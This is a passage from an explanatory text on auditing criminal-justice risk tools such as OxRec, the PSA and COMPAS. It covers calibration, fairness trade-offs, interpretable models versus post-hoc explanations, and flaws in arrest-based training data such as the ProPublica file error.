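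There is good reason to doubt the Swedish weights because, according to the Inspectorate, the Swedish and Dutch definitions differ for 11 of the 13 inputs. In Sweden, having a job meant paid work for at least four hours a month, but Dutch staff also count volunteering and caring for one's children. The Swedish researchers used diagnoses of alcohol use disorder, while the Dutch validation used a note that the person drank a lot. The highest education category covered 6% of the Swedish prisoners and 42% of the Dutch ones, so a weight estimated from a small minority now applies to a large group.

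The Dutch version also switches off two original inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. The service removed migration background because using it would be direct ethnic discrimination. Everyone instead gets 30.75% of the immigrant weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who were immigrants, and this produces the 0.039 in the formula. The substitution matters little, since it changes everyone's total by the same amount and the recalibration allows for it. Switching off severe mental illness is worse, because people with psychosis get scores that are too low. OxRec scores everyone as though they had no such illness, and staff cannot enter it. The Inspectorate's 21% includes the effect of both omissions, so correcting the software would not reduce it to zero.

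Labels can also change meaning from one place to another. In Sweden, "high" risk of violent reoffending meant more than 50% within two years. For the Dutch version, the researchers chose 30% to keep roughly the same share of people in each category as before. Of the Dutch prisoners above 30%, 27% committed a new violent offence within two years, and they made up only 12% of all the prisoners who did. Dutch staff also use STATIC-99R, a tool for male sex offenders on which "high" starts at 19.6%. They see only the label for that tool, not the percentage, and could easily assume that "high" means the same on both.

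A validation in one country is weak evidence of the level of risk in another. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, found that OxRec had an AUC of 0.71 in England, slightly better than in the Netherlands. But 43% of the English group reoffended violently within two years, compared with 16% of the Dutch prisoners, so a formula calibrated for one group would give badly wrong risk estimates for the other.

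Local results also go out of date. Fazel and colleagues recalibrated OxRec and checked its calibration on the same Dutch records, so a good match was to be expected. A stronger test would use people whom staff scored after 2018. Its results would need careful interpretation, because people with high scores may get more supervision or treatment, and if that reduces reoffending, the tool will seem to have overestimated their risk.

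### How staff used the score

The probation service's training material describes OxRec as a support for staff, who may depart from it if they give reasons. The Inspectorate found that other parts of the training pushed staff towards the score. A training podcast told them that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that staff who thought a risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the score was only a point or two below medium and adjust their judgment. Using the wrong drug weight could alone move a score by two points.

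The software copied the score into the report automatically. It prompted staff for their own assessment immediately after showing the score, which makes anchoring likely. These assessments matched OxRec in 78% of cases but, as in Dane County, this figure does not measure how often the tool changed anyone's mind. Of the five staff members the Inspectorate interviewed, some gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and some used it to decide doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score.

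The Inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mentioned an OxRec estimate. All of these estimates were for general reoffending, where the errors were larger. The Inspectorate did not investigate whether the scores affected any sentences.

The Inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. Van Bruggen told parliament that an earlier pause would have been irresponsible because staff first needed new working arrangements. At the usual rate, they would have used the tool more than 20,000 times between July and the pause. A plan for working without the tool, written before it was installed, could have shortened the delay.

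The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) sets out the next steps. Staff continue to assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and colleagues check their work. The service intends to bring OxRec back, but only after verifying the whole program. In March 2026 the tool was still paused with no return date, and an update to parliament was due in the autumn.

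### Testing across groups

An overseer should also compare a tool's errors by sex, age and ethnic group. Leaving one of these characteristics out of the formula does not make the errors equal across groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a tool that treats women like men may overestimate women's risk. They also note that age can stand in for race in American data, because Black defendants tend to be younger.

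Besides calibration, three measures are useful. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Detection is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. A tool generally cannot have the same values of these measures for every group when the groups have different base rates, even though fairness may seem to require it.

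Suppose that 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend, and that precision and detection are both 60% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 17% (120 of 700) |

People in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. With base rate $b$, precision $v$ and detection $d$, the false-positive rate is

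$$\frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times d$$

If precision and detection are the same in both groups, only the first fraction differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B. A builder could instead aim for a false-positive rate of 17% and detection of 60% in both groups. In group A, the tool would then flag 300 reoffenders and about 86 others, so precision would be 78%, compared with 60% in group B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

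Base rates differ in practice. According to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026), nearly half of former prisoners in the Netherlands come back into contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or probation supervision. In the Dutch validation of OxRec, the recalibrated formula was well calibrated on average for both prisoners and people on probation. Yet among people who did not reoffend, it put 69% of prisoners at medium risk or above, compared with 31% of those on probation.

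A difference in false-positive rates therefore doesn't prove that a builder made a mistake. A difference in calibration is a better sign of one, and the builder can often correct it, as with the swapped formulas. Equal calibration also lets a judge read a 40% risk in the same way for everyone. But if defendants who would not have reoffended get a "high" label more often in one group than in another, those in the first group may reasonably object. To equalise the false-positive rates, a court would usually need a different threshold for each group, and two people with the same risk could then get different labels. Statistics cannot show which approach is fairer. The comparison also depends on arrest or conviction records, which may misstate how much crime each group commits.

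OxRec raises a more specific question about discrimination because it uses income and a neighbourhood score. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. As the Inspectorate observes, a substantial improvement in the predictions is therefore unlikely. Nobody had compared OxRec with a version that left out both inputs. The Inspectorate concluded that the current use violates the ban on discrimination, while the ministry wants further research.

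The Dutch validation of OxRec did not test the tool by migration background, because its data did not record it. A tool may have to ignore ethnicity, but testers need that information to compare the tool's errors across groups. A statistics office could link the records and release only totals for each group. Results for small groups need caution because they are less certain. If a tool flags 100 people in a group and 60 reoffend, its precision (the share of flagged people who reoffend) is 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

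### A checklist for the overseer

1. Recalculate scores by hand from the published formula before the tool is installed. Try every possible answer, and include cases just above and below each cut-off, such as detentions of five and seven months. Investigate any difference larger than rounding.
2. Compare the definition of each input on the local form with the one in the builder's study. If they differ, or if the tool leaves out an input, ask the builder to re-estimate the weights.
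3. Validate the tool on recent local cases. Report the AUC and calibration separately for each formula the tool uses and for each group of people, with the number of people behind every figure.
4. Decide which differences between groups would be unacceptable before looking at the results.
5. Repeat the hand calculations after every change to the software, however small, and repeat the validation at fixed intervals and after any major change in the law or in who gets a score.
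6. Name one person who is responsible for these checks and can suspend the tool, and keep a written plan for working without it.
7. If a fault turns up, rerun the past cases through the corrected tool and tell the courts and the people whose labels change.

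## Reading the model and testing explanations of a single score

A program can follow its formula exactly even if the formula gives too much weight to the wrong facts. An overseer has to read the model to find this out, which takes minutes if the model is a short table of points. If the model is complex, even its builder may be unable to read it, and the overseer then has to rely on a second program to explain what the first one did.

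### Scoring a defendant by hand

Anyone can read the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool from the Dane County trial, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all its points. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a pending charge and one conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious offence), which did not lead to a jail sentence. He also missed one hearing last year. A dash in the table means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

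| Factor | His answer | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent offence and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
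| Missed hearings in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearings before that | None | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

A fixed table converts the totals into the results in the last row. The violence flag requires at least four points, so this man does not get the flag.

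His lawyer can now work out which mistakes in the file would change a score. If a court had dismissed the pending charge before the arrest, the new-arrest total would drop from seven points to four, and the score from 5 to 3. The total for missing court would drop from four points to three, but that score would stay at 4, because three and four points convert to the same score.

*Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022) requires every report to show the person's result on each factor, so a lawyer can check the score by hand. It also forbids staff to produce the scores by hand, because people make mistakes. The lawyer's calculation is therefore a check on the software and does not replace it. An overseer can also check the whole model, since the new-arrest score has at most 288 possible combinations of answers and a complete list fits on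 a few pages.

Being able to read the points doesn't show that they are right. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the points seem to come from a logistic regression whose odds ratios the builders rounded to whole numbers. (An odds ratio of 3 means that a factor triples the odds.) *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that the original data covered about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. The points are the same everywhere, so a judge needs a local validation to know how many people with a score of 5 get arrested again in her county.

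A published table of points lets people argue about the builders' choices. A pending charge adds more points to the score for a new arrest than any other answer, although no court has convicted the defendant of it. A defence lawyer who sees this can object in open court.

### Why a builder cannot follow hundreds of trees

Suppose a builder combines 500 decision trees, each of which leads to a number after six yes-or-no questions. Each tree has 64 endpoints, so the model has 32,000. To score one defendant, a computer answers 3,000 questions and averages the 500 resulting numbers.

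The builder can print every question and check the arithmetic, but she can't say how the model treats age. Age may appear in hundreds of the questions, with different cut-offs, and each question affects only the people whose earlier answers lead to it. Being a year older might move a defendant to a different branch in 40 trees, raising the number in 25 and lowering it in 15. For a defendant with a different record, the same change might have the opposite effect. In boosted trees, such as those in the New York bail study, a single tree means even less by itself because it only corrects the errors of the trees before it.

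The builder can reproduce any score but cannot give a general rule that a lawyer could dispute. She can only run cases through the model and describe the results.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model does not have to be complex to be accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age and number of convictions. When Rudin, a computer scientist, helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them brought significant improvements.

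Her objection to post-hoc explanations is partly logical. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the court could use the explanation and discard the model. Any other explanation must be wrong for some people. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time gives one defendant in ten a false account, and nobody can tell which defendants those are.

An explanation can reproduce every score and still be false. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, and both are correlated with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, might predict the same scores from race. The resulting explanation, that a defendant is high risk "because he is Black", would seriously mislead a judge because the original model does not use race.

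Rudin also argues that judges cannot sensibly combine a black-box score with facts from outside the database. COMPAS, for example, does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score already does.

As an alternative, she presents a model that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
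2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The builder chooses $\lambda$, the penalty for each extra rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, which is one reason builders often don't try. For the Florida data, CORELS found it in under a minute.

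These rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data, but that doesn't make them acceptable. They predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a woman of the same age with the same record. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) does not recommend using a model like this one, but says that people can at least see what it computes and criticise it.

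### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The most direct evidence comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*. They trained interpretable and black-box models on records from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six kinds of new conviction, from drug offences to violence, within six months and within two years. The black-box models did not do significantly better than the interpretable ones in any of these 12 tasks. Some of the interpretable models fit in a table on one page, while others need a set of graphs.

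Several of the interpretable models also predicted better than COMPAS and the PSA. This supports Rudin, a co-author of the paper, less than it may seem to. The PSA is itself interpretable, so outperforming it is not evidence against black boxes. The new models also had the advantage of being trained on local data, and Wang and colleagues found that models predicted less well when moved from one state to the other.

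However, *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) compared models on parole data from Georgia and found trade-offs among all three qualities, with no model consistently the best.

These studies all used short lists of facts. Complex models have a greater potential advantage with material that nobody has yet reduced to a few columns, such as police reports or recordings of hearings. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains with images, but she thinks builders can make even those models partly readable. Lin and colleagues' experiments with plain logistic regression showed that more information doesn't always require a more complex model.

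A court could use a language model to pick out facts from a police report, such as homelessness or a threat to a witness, and have a clerk confirm them before they go into a readable points table. A mistake would then appear as a wrong entry that the defendant could dispute. The court would still have to measure how much accuracy it lost compared with a model that bases its score on the whole report.

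Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. On the evidence from Florida and Kentucky, the stricter law would rule out most black-box reoffending scores. It might rule out very few tools that read text. The weaker requirement is useful for both kinds of tool, and a court can already impose it by writing it into the contract.

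### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS dates from the 1990s, and its designers started from the Level of Service Inventory. Its core version has 137 questions, including whether the person's parents have ever been in prison and how many friends take illegal drugs. Its scores for general and violent reoffending run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

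Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple formula using only age and total number of previous convictions predicted almost as well as COMPAS.

Equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that COMPAS computes risk from only six inputs, and that most of the 137 questions concern a person's needs, such as treatment. It also argued that the two-input formula might be overfitted, meaning it fitted quirks of the Florida data and would do worse elsewhere. Overfitting is unlikely to explain much, since a formula with two weights can pick up few quirks from about 7,000 records. But equivant is right that nobody had shown the formula would work elsewhere.

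The number of inputs, which is disputed, affects how often clerical errors change a score. Rudin calculates that if staff get 1% of answers wrong, more than half of forms with over 130 answers will contain an error. With 130 answers, the figure is 73%. But only errors in answers that feed into the score can change it. Rudin and colleagues later put the number of such answers at no more than 26 for the violence score, several of which can feed into one input. At the same error rate, about 23% of forms would contain an error in those 26 answers, compared with 9% for the PSA's nine factors.

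Two formulas can be equally accurate but work differently, so we can infer little from Dressel and Farid's result about what COMPAS computes. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to find out what it computes in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They began with the company's guide, which describes the violence score as a weighted sum of five things: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and earlier failures to comply with court orders or supervision.

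They reasoned that people arrested for the first time, with nothing else to raise their scores, should have the lowest possible score for their age. In a plot of everyone's score against age, the bottom edge of the points should therefore show the effect of age alone. According to the guide, that edge should be a straight line, but it was bent. Each extra year lowered the violence score by 0.205 on the program's internal scale up to about age 22, but by only 0.025 after 48.

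The company answered that its guide was an informal description for practitioners and was not meant to cover transformations of the inputs. This nearly confirms the finding, because anyone who took the equation printed in the guide literally would have misunderstood the tool.

Stevenson and Slobogin attribute roughly 60% of the violence score to age (*Breaking open the "black box"*, Prison Policy Initiative, 2018). On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. Judges often see youth as a reason for leniency, as in Virginia, so a judge who doesn't know how much age contributes to a high score may unintentionally punish a defendant for being young.

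The nonlinear effect of age also weakens one of the arguments that journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica made in 2016, when they reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In their regression, race still predicted the scores after they had allowed for age and criminal record, but they had assumed a straight-line effect of age. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so race could have seemed important because the regression fitted age badly. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted the nonlinear age effect, race added little. In their best model of what remained of the general score, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it.

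ProPublica's other argument, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have high scores, doesn't depend on the regression. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was just as unequal by that measure.

The researchers were less successful with criminal history, which at first seemed to have surprisingly little effect on the scores. The company then pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a somewhat clearer pattern appeared, and they now think cleaner data might reveal the full effect. They also had none of the answers about education, work or drug use, so nobody outside the company can say how much those matter. The reconstruction describes the scores in one Florida county and may not hold for other versions of COMPAS.

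Some people with long and violent records had the lowest possible score. Rudin and colleagues suspect missing or mistyped inputs, but they could not check this without the formula. Typing errors also affect readable tools. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history wrongly into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant killed a bystander after his release. With a simple tool, though, someone who looks for the mistake can find it.

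### Dividing a score among its inputs

If nobody can read a model, an expert can still use a post-hoc method to explain a single score. Many of these methods rely on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a joint effort among the participants. For a risk score, these methods assign each input a share of the difference between the defendant's score and the average score in a reference group.

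The software calculates what the model would predict if it knew only some facts about the defendant. It keeps those facts fixed, fills in the others from people in the reference group, and averages the results. If $S$ is the set of known facts, $v(S)$ is that average. With $n$ inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

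$N$ is the set of all inputs, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The bracket shows how much the prediction changes when input $i$ is added to $S$. That change depends on which inputs are already in $S$, so the formula averages it over every possible order of adding the inputs.

Take a model with two inputs, age and earlier convictions ("priors").

| Facts known about the defendant | Average predicted risk |
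|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Priors | 40% |
| Age | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

Adding the priors first raises the risk by 20 points, from 20% to 40%. Adding them after age raises it by 30 points, from 30% to 60%, so their average contribution is 25 points. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, or 15 on average. The two averages add up to 40 points, the difference between 20% and 60%.

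Suppose the expert chooses another reference group, with the same mix of ages, in which everyone has the same priors as the defendant. The average risk in this group is 40%. Priors get zero points because everyone in the group has them, and age gets all 20 points between 40% and the defendant's 60%. The model, the defendant and the score are the same as before, but priors, previously the main reason given for the score, are no longer part of the explanation.

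This could seriously mislead a defendant whose file contains someone else's conviction. The second explanation gives no points to that conviction, even though it is the error. Even the first doesn't show what the correct score would be. Its 25 points compare the defendant with a mixture of people, some of whom have priors, so subtracting them from 60% doesn't give the score for a clean record. For someone of this age, that score might be 22% rather than 35%. To find out, someone has to enter the corrected record and run the tool again.

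Shapley values can also give points to a fact that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only priors, predicting a 60% risk for defendants who have them and 20% for everyone else. Half of all defendants have priors, so the average prediction is 40%. In one ethnic group, 75% have priors. If the software estimates missing facts from the known ones, learning that a defendant belongs to this group raises the expected prediction to 50%. For a member of the group with priors, ethnicity then gets 5 percentage points and priors get 15.

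The software can avoid this by filling in each missing fact without regard to the others. Ethnicity then gets zero points. But the software may test the model on impossible people, such as an 18-year-old with 15 years of adult convictions, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. An expert who presents Shapley values in court should therefore state the reference group and how the software filled in the missing facts.

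### Changing one fact

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, for example "with one fewer conviction, the score would be medium". Unlike a Shapley value, it is a claim that anyone with access to the tool can test by changing the input and running the tool again.

There may be many such changes. The 21-year-old with a new-arrest score of 5 on the PSA would have a 4 with any one of three changes: no misdemeanour conviction, no missed hearing, or an age of 23. He would have a 3 without the pending charge. All four explanations are true, so whoever chooses which one to give can direct attention to the conviction or away from it.

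EU judges have said that explaining what change would have altered the result may be enough in automated credit decisions, but Rudin thinks this generally falls short in high-stakes ones. The smallest such change differs from person to person, and knowing it doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give a fact that isn't in the database, such as a new place on a drug treatment programme.

A counterfactual can also describe an impossible person. If a defendant disputes a felony conviction, removing the conviction but leaving the resulting prison sentence gives the wrong answer. The tester has to change every entry that depends on the disputed fact.

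### When explanations disagree

Shapley values are one of several ways to divide a score among the inputs. Another common method makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets, including one of defendants with COMPAS scores. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The researchers also interviewed data scientists, who had no principled way to settle such disagreements and tended to use rules of thumb.

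Two methods can disagree without either being faulty. In the two-input example, priors are worth 20 points to someone who starts with no facts and 30 to someone who already knows the defendant's age. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A lawyer who sees only a chart with a bar for each input can't tell which is being measured, and each side can hire an expert whose method suits its case.

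Some attribution methods, including Shapley values, require the contributions to add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that if the model is flexible enough, as neural networks are, these contributions can be no better than guessing at predicting how the model will respond when an input changes.

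For example, two models could each predict an average risk of 20% and give a defendant with four convictions a risk of 60%. Convictions are the only input, so both explanations attribute the 40-point difference to them. In the first model, risk rises steadily with the number of convictions, and the same defendant with three would have a 50% risk. In the second, risk peaks at 65% with three convictions. Removing one conviction would lower the defendant's score in the first model and raise it in the second, even though the explanations are identical.

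This problem doesn't arise with the PSA's raw points, because each answer adds a fixed number regardless of the other answers. For a complex model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model directly with repeated runs, which can work better than elaborate attribution methods.

Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, so a court should give more weight to an explanation from an independent expert with full access to the tool than to one from the tool's builder.

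### Which explanation fits which legal question

*The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks) argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithms and work out case by case what these must contain, because different people need them for different purposes. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes general explanations of how a system works from specific explanations of one output. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, offers only general explanations. These may help a court decide whether to use the system, but they give a litigant little to use in challenging a particular prediction.

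A person who wants to contest an input needs the list of inputs and a second run of the model with the corrected facts. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose case Rudin and colleagues describe, was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake, but without access to the calculation he could not show that it had changed his score. A second run with the corrected form would have shown whether it had, which Shapley values would not have done. The parole board could have ordered that run without making the builder reveal its formula.

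An overseer looking for an unlawful factor should first check whether the model uses it directly. If the model is readable, the overseer can find the factor in the formula, as with the rule about young men in the CORELS list. If the model is a black box that accepts the factor as an input, the overseer can change only that input across many test cases and see whether the scores change. Even if they don't, other inputs may act as proxies for the factor. Testing for that requires comparing error rates across groups and asking the builder for a version without the suspected inputs. Nobody did this for the neighbourhood score in OxRec. An explanation of one person's score can't establish indirect discrimination, as the example with five points for ethnicity shows.

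Post-hoc methods are more useful here for finding things to investigate. Rudin, who opposes them in high-stakes decisions, describes a neural network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's illness. She thinks even an imperfect explanation would have exposed this. Investigators can tolerate some false leads because they check each one before acting on it.

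Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether an explanation has to be faithful to what the system did or only plausible. They regard this as a moral question about what the right to contest a decision is for. If the right exists to correct errors, the explanation must be faithful, because a plausible but false one leads a defendant to argue about the wrong fact. The reasons that language models write for their own answers can also be plausible but false.

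Even a faithful explanation covers only the score. "Priors added 25 points" explains why the number is high, but not why the law permits detention at that level of risk or why a less restrictive condition would not be enough. With a readable model, the judge can see which facts the score already includes, avoid counting them twice, and explain how much weight she gives the rest. With a black box, she can state what the score predicts and how accurate it has been for local defendants, but her reasons for detaining someone must come from facts she has examined herself.

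## Inspecting the training data

An overseer can read every weight in a formula and still not know whether the data used to set those weights was sound. Risk scores are usually built from police and court records, which a statistician can check with ordinary software. A language model's training data includes more text than anyone could read.

### What a rearrest record measures

Tools meant to predict reoffending usually predict a new arrest or conviction, because no database records crimes by people the police never caught. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that researchers who run validation studies often give too little attention to how such outcomes come about.

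*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Averaged across the states, 73% of murders led to an arrest, compared with 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. The true rates are probably lower, because these figures exclude unreported crimes. A tool trained on arrests may therefore seriously underestimate the risk that a sex offender will reoffend.

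The chance that an assault leads to an arrest also varies by location. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults (those without a weapon or serious injury) in Memphis, and in 54% in the Nashville area. Part of this gap may come from record-keeping, since some police forces may not report incidents that end without an arrest. Suppose two defendants, one in each city, both have a 40% chance of committing one such assault that the police hear about. The Memphis defendant has a 10% chance of being arrested for it, and the Nashville defendant has a 22% chance. A tool that uses the city as an input would give the Nashville defendant twice the risk, and both scores would be well calibrated when validated against arrests.

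In this example, adding the city as an input makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) analyses this problem, which is another reason to test OxRec without its neighbourhood score.

The effect on racial groups depends on the crime. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, police made an arrest in 36% of robberies with white offenders and 19% of those with Black offenders. The gap was about as large for aggravated assaults, somewhat smaller for simple assaults and close to zero for rape. Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. Memphis, with its low arrest rate, accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. But for drug and traffic offences, which police often seek out, there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher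 risk of arrest. A builder therefore can't correct the bias by adjusting all of one group's scores in the same direction.

Builders could limit the model to predicting arrests for violent crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that these arrests are more meaningful but much scarcer, which makes the model harder to train.

Researchers need other sources to estimate how much crime the records miss. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate the share of crimes that lead to an arrest, then divides the number of arrests by that share. For example, if 26% of assaults lead to an arrest, 52 arrests imply 200 assaults. Such estimates can show whether a tool that looks fair when tested against arrests would still look fair when tested against estimated crimes, but they describe groups, so they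 can't correct one defendant's record.

Missed hearings have a similar problem. Bao, Zhou and colleagues note in *It's COMPASlicated* that people often call this outcome "flight risk", although it generally includes everyone who did not appear, even those who couldn't get transport or time off work. A text-message reminder might be enough for those defendants, but not for someone planning to leave the country. The builder can separate the two groups only if a clerk recorded the reason.

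### An error in the COMPAS data

In 2016 ProPublica published the data behind its reporting on COMPAS, and researchers have reused them in many studies of fairness. The data cover people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014 and record their new arrests up to the end of March 2016. A file meant to measure reoffending within two years should include only people scored by 1 April 2014, so that everyone is followed for two full years.

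Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its cutoff date for COMPAS scores only to people who did not reoffend. Someone scored in October 2014, after the cutoff, stayed in the data if they were arrested again and was dropped otherwise. This added 998 reoffenders to the data.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
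| Reoffended within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Reoffending rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Precision of medium and high scores | 61% | 52% |
| False-positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |

A developer who calibrated a new tool on the uncorrected file would overestimate risk by about nine percentage points on average. The correction does not change the false-positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's best-known finding therefore still holds that among people who did not reoffend, 44.8% of Black defendants had medium or high scores, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Barenstein thinks the company that built COMPAS is unlikely to have made the same mistake.

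Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's data by plotting how many people the county had scored each week. The plot for people who did not reoffend stopped in April 2014, while the one for reoffenders continued to December. This took no knowledge of criminal law, yet the company used the faulty data in its reply to ProPublica without noticing the error. Publishing data lets others check it but doesn't ensure that anyone will, and Barenstein's paper came out three years after ProPublica released the files.

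The same plots showed a sharp drop in records for June and July 2013, which Barenstein could not explain. The drop was already in the data that the county supplied, so only someone who knew how the county kept its records could say whether the county had scored fewer people or lost some records.

Other faults can be seen only by someone who knows what the data are for. Bao and colleagues point out that the two-year follow-up counts arrests after a defendant's case has closed, whereas a bail judge needs to know the risk before trial. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the data do not clearly show who was in jail before trial. Researchers who want to allow for selective labels therefore have to guess who was.

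### What an audit can find

| Problem | What the data can show | What needs outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How often arrests occur, by place and group | How many crimes led to no arrest |
| Missing cases | Blank fields and gaps in the dates | Why the cases are missing and how they differ |
| Entry errors | Duplicates, contradictions and impossible values | Whether a plausible entry is true |
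| Ageing | The date of the newest record and changes in rates | Changes in law and policing |

A plausible false entry is difficult to find because it looks like a correct one. Some tools use the charges that police enter at booking, before anyone else has reviewed them. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood, and two people on the same street might answer it differently. A court could measure this kind of inconsistency by having two members of staff separately fill in the same 100 forms and comparing their answers.

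Software can search for wrong labels by training a model on the records and flagging those whose labels contradict the model's confident predictions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, explains that this method assumes errors are rare. If they are common and consistent, the model learns to treat them as correct. Such a search would be unlikely to flag Memphis's missing arrests, because an assault without an arrest is normal there.

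A tool's builder has to decide questions about old records that a statistician can't settle, such as whether to count a conviction for something that is no longer a crime and whether a missed hearing should expire after some years. Bao and colleagues note that different models can be about equally accurate, so a court may be able to insist on leaving out such records without losing much accuracy. The population can also change after the data are collected. OxRec's weights, for instance, still come from people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009.

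### Searching more text than anyone could read

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 15 trillion tokens, the pieces into which software splits text. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 11 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute without stopping would take one person about 85,000 years.

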